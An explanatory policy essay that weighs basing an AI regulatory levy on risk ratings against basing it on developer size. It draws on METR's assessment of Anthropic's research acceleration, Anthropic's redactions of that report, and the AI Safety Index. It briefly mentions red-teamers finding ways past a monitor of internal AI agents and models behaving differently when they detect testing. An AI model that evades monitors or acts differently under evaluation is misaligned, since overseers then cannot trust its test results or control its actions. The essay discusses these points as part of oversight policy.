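Figures on internal controls are hard to interpret without an outside check. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. That low rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed most of what they did wrong. To find out, somebody has to attack the monitor. An employee of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. In October METR reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI also found new weaknesses.

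A developer can also rate itself wrongly in good faith. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. The company then retroactively gave itself a worse rating for that danger, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If a levy had depended on the rating, Anthropic would have underpaid for most of a year, and disclosing the gap would have meant admitting that it owed money.

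### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has carried out the closest existing check on a developer's account of its own risk. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. This matters because a developer whose models improve twice as fast may have half as long to prepare for each new danger.

METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on the computing power used in training, staff surveys and records of its spending on AI agents. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

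That much work would cost about $265,000 at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's cost per staff member. A rater that did as much for each of the five kinds of evidence at each of five developers would spend about $6.6 million a year.

Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work. Donors fund METR and committed about $71 million in the six months to August. Anthropic therefore can't punish METR by withholding a fee, but it could refuse access next time. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies now grant evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

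METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main evidence was an index combining scores on many tests, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

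Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

That range would matter a great deal if a levy depended on it. Suppose a regulator increased a $2 million levy proportionally, by half for each multiple above the old pace. The surcharge would be $100,000 at 1.1 times the old pace, $400,000 at 1.4, $900,000 at 1.9 and $1.9 million at 2.9. Anthropic could argue for the lowest figure and its competitors for the highest, using defensible methods.

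### What Anthropic published and what it removed

In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, which METR read, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

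METR judged that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

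Anthropic's wording was true, since 1.97 is less than two. But if a surcharge had started at two, the same wording would have saved the company money, and readers of only the public version could not have known how close the figure was to two. A rater would need the private version, the underlying data and the power to reject favourable wording.

Anthropic also redacted METR's own report before publication. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which could redact anything that was not public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public now has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

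McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up too, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He said the company was still assessing this trade-off.

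The safety argument for the redactions is reasonable, but the same details would also help Anthropic's competitors commercially, so outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions it explains. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) An official supervisor could read everything in confidence, as bank examiners do. But if the levy recovered a fixed total, each developer's rating would also change the bills of its competitors, who would have to accept charges based on evidence they couldn't see. A second team with the same access could reassure them by repeating part of the work.

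Giving raters more access also creates more places from which secrets can leak. In two security incidents at METR earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Nguyen and colleagues expect a body with early access to every frontier developer's models to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

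METR's reviews were easier to publish when it had less access. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but asked for no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A rule that judged evaluators by how much they published would therefore favour those with the least access.

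In May, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer (Language Log, *The effect of AI tools on coding*). The tools are much better now, but that doesn't make people better at judging their own speed.

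### The AI Safety Index

The best-known unofficial grades appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute is a think tank that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its index grades companies in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The grades draw on public material and information from the companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

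A panel of AI academics and governance experts grades the companies. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies answered the institute's survey for the previous edition. Every company in that edition got a D or an F for existential safety, which includes its plans for controlling superintelligent AI.

None of the nine companies in the summer edition of the AI Safety Index scored above a C+. Anthropic came first with a score of 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind both received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

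eWeek cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use, because they mix technical assessment with governance and transparency. A company can improve its grade by publishing more, which helps the public but doesn't by itself make a model safer. Some of the grading also depends on values. The reviewers described the industry's move into military work as an emerging harm, and a government that buys military AI might disagree.

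The index can still be a useful guide for customers or journalists, but it would be a poor basis for setting a levy. If a C brought a 50% surcharge and a C+ brought none, OpenAI would pay 50% more than Anthropic because of a 0.38-point gap in their scores, while the 0.27-point gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind would make no difference to what they paid.

### Do different raters agree?

There is little evidence on whether different raters would give a company the same grade. SaferAI, a French non-profit, published ratings of companies' risk management in July 2025, the same month as an earlier edition of the index. Both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but SaferAI placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the index placed Google DeepMind third and Meta fifth. Either rater would have produced the same result under a scheme that rewarded only the top company, but not under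 one that charged every company by rank.

The index's rankings have also changed quickly. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The companies' practices may have changed that much in seven months, but the institute could test how much the rankings depend on the graders by giving the same evidence to two separate panels.

Raters may also seem to disagree because they are measuring different things. Anthropic rated the danger from its models as low, METR agreed that the danger from automated research was low, and the index gave the company a C+. All three could be right, because a developer with mediocre safeguards poses little risk of catastrophe while its models are too weak to cause one. Whoever sets a levy would have to decide whether to base it on the present danger or on the quality of the company's preparations.

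Even colleagues with similar information can disagree. METR reported considerable disagreement within the team that assessed Anthropic. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, published a separate analysis of Anthropic's figures on researchers' productivity and noted that others at METR disagreed with it. Such disagreement is normal in research, but a developer charged a large levy would cite the dissenters to contest it.

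### Why AI is harder to rate than a bank

Bank examiners disagree too, but they have capital ratios that mean much the same thing from one year to the next. An AI test can no longer show which new models are more capable once they all get nearly full marks. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had reached that point by August, which left the company less sure of its "low" rating. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, and that certifying a system at one moment doesn't work if it keeps changing. If Anthropic now makes two years' progress in one, an annual rating goes out of date twice as fast as it used to.

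Test results also depend on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task on 10% of attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably record a failure, but a criminal who lets it try ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. Better tools and instructions can raise the success rate further. A developer that paid a higher levy for dangerous models would have a reason to test them half-heartedly, just as some banks chose risk models that made their loans look safe.

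High scores can mislead as well. METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed a popular programming test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes a similar criticism of METR's own tests, pointing out that no model then tested had succeeded on more than 30% of the messier, more realistic half of the tasks. Models have improved greatly since, but a rater still has to decide how much weight to give tidy tasks that are easy to grade. Models may also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them.

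Companies' own measures can be hard to compare. Anthropic estimates that AI led 26% of its measured research and development work by August, up from less than 1% in February. It wants other developers to publish similar figures but acknowledges that no standard method exists. It also estimated that about 6% of its research computing in one week of July went to safety work. If a levy offered a discount for reaching 10%, a developer could qualify by relabelling projects as safety work.

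The greatest difference from banking is the lack of past losses. The FDIC could check its nine groups of banks against many years of failures. Suppose a regulator correctly rates three AI developers as good, each with a 1% chance of a catastrophe per year, and two as poor, each with a 2% chance. After ten years, there is a 49% chance that no catastrophe has happened. If exactly one has, there is a 43% chance that it happened at a well-rated developer. A decade of results would therefore provide almost no evidence of whether the ratings were right.

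Smaller incidents happen often enough to be counted, but developers often report them themselves, and charging for them would give developers a reason to stay silent. The regulator could instead use problems that outsiders find, such as the number of ways testers get past a developer's monitoring in three weeks. This would show whether ratings predict ordinary failures, but would not prove that they predict catastrophes, which may have different causes.

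### Charging by rating or by size

The best argument for charging developers by rating straight away is that a charge based on size is also a guess about risk, and a worse one, because it ignores how careful a developer is. A rating only has to be right more often than wrong to improve on that. A regulator that waits for proof that ratings are accurate might not get it for decades, or until there is a catastrophe.

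Suppose a rating identifies the riskier of two developers 70% of the time, and the one with the worse rating pays an extra $1 million. On average, the riskier developer would pay $400,000 more than the safer one. That is a modest improvement on charging both the same. The regulator would also have to publish its standards, and directors would have a reason to ask why their company was rated poorly.

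The best argument for charging by size first is that the surcharge could make the rating less accurate. The riskier developer might cut the rater's accuracy from 70% to 40% by testing less thoroughly and writing more cautiously. That would save it an average of $300,000 a year, and the safer developer would pay more than the riskier one. The regulator might not notice, because it has no reliable record of losses to compare with its ratings.

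Tying the levy to the risk rating would also leave the regulator with less information. Anthropic disclosed its filter gap and gave METR access when it had no levy to worry about. A law could compel access but not candour, and staff would probably be less candid if each admission might raise the levy. The deterrent would be weak, since a $1 million surcharge is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. A larger surcharge would deter more, but it would also increase the reward for looking safe.

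The history of deposit insurance gives only limited support for charging AI developers by risk rating immediately. The FDIC's first risk-based premiums were crude but still ranked banks correctly. However, American supervisors had adopted their common rating system in 1979, fourteen years before the FDIC began charging for poor ratings. Hundreds of banks failed in between, so the ratings already had a track record when the FDIC began using them to set premiums.

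The case for basing the levy on size at first is stronger than the case for basing it on risk ratings. Revenue is the most practical measure of size because auditors already check it. The regulator should still rate developers from the first year and use the ratings to decide where to send its staff. It could also bill developers by the hour for any unusual amount of supervision, which would cover the extra cost without a risk score.

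To find out whether the ratings are reliable enough to base charges on, the regulator could have two teams rate the same developer separately and see whether they agree. It could also check whether outsiders later discover more problems at poorly rated developers. A few years of good results would justify a small surcharge. The regulator would have to keep repeating both checks after the surcharge began, because developers would then have more reason to manipulate their ratings.
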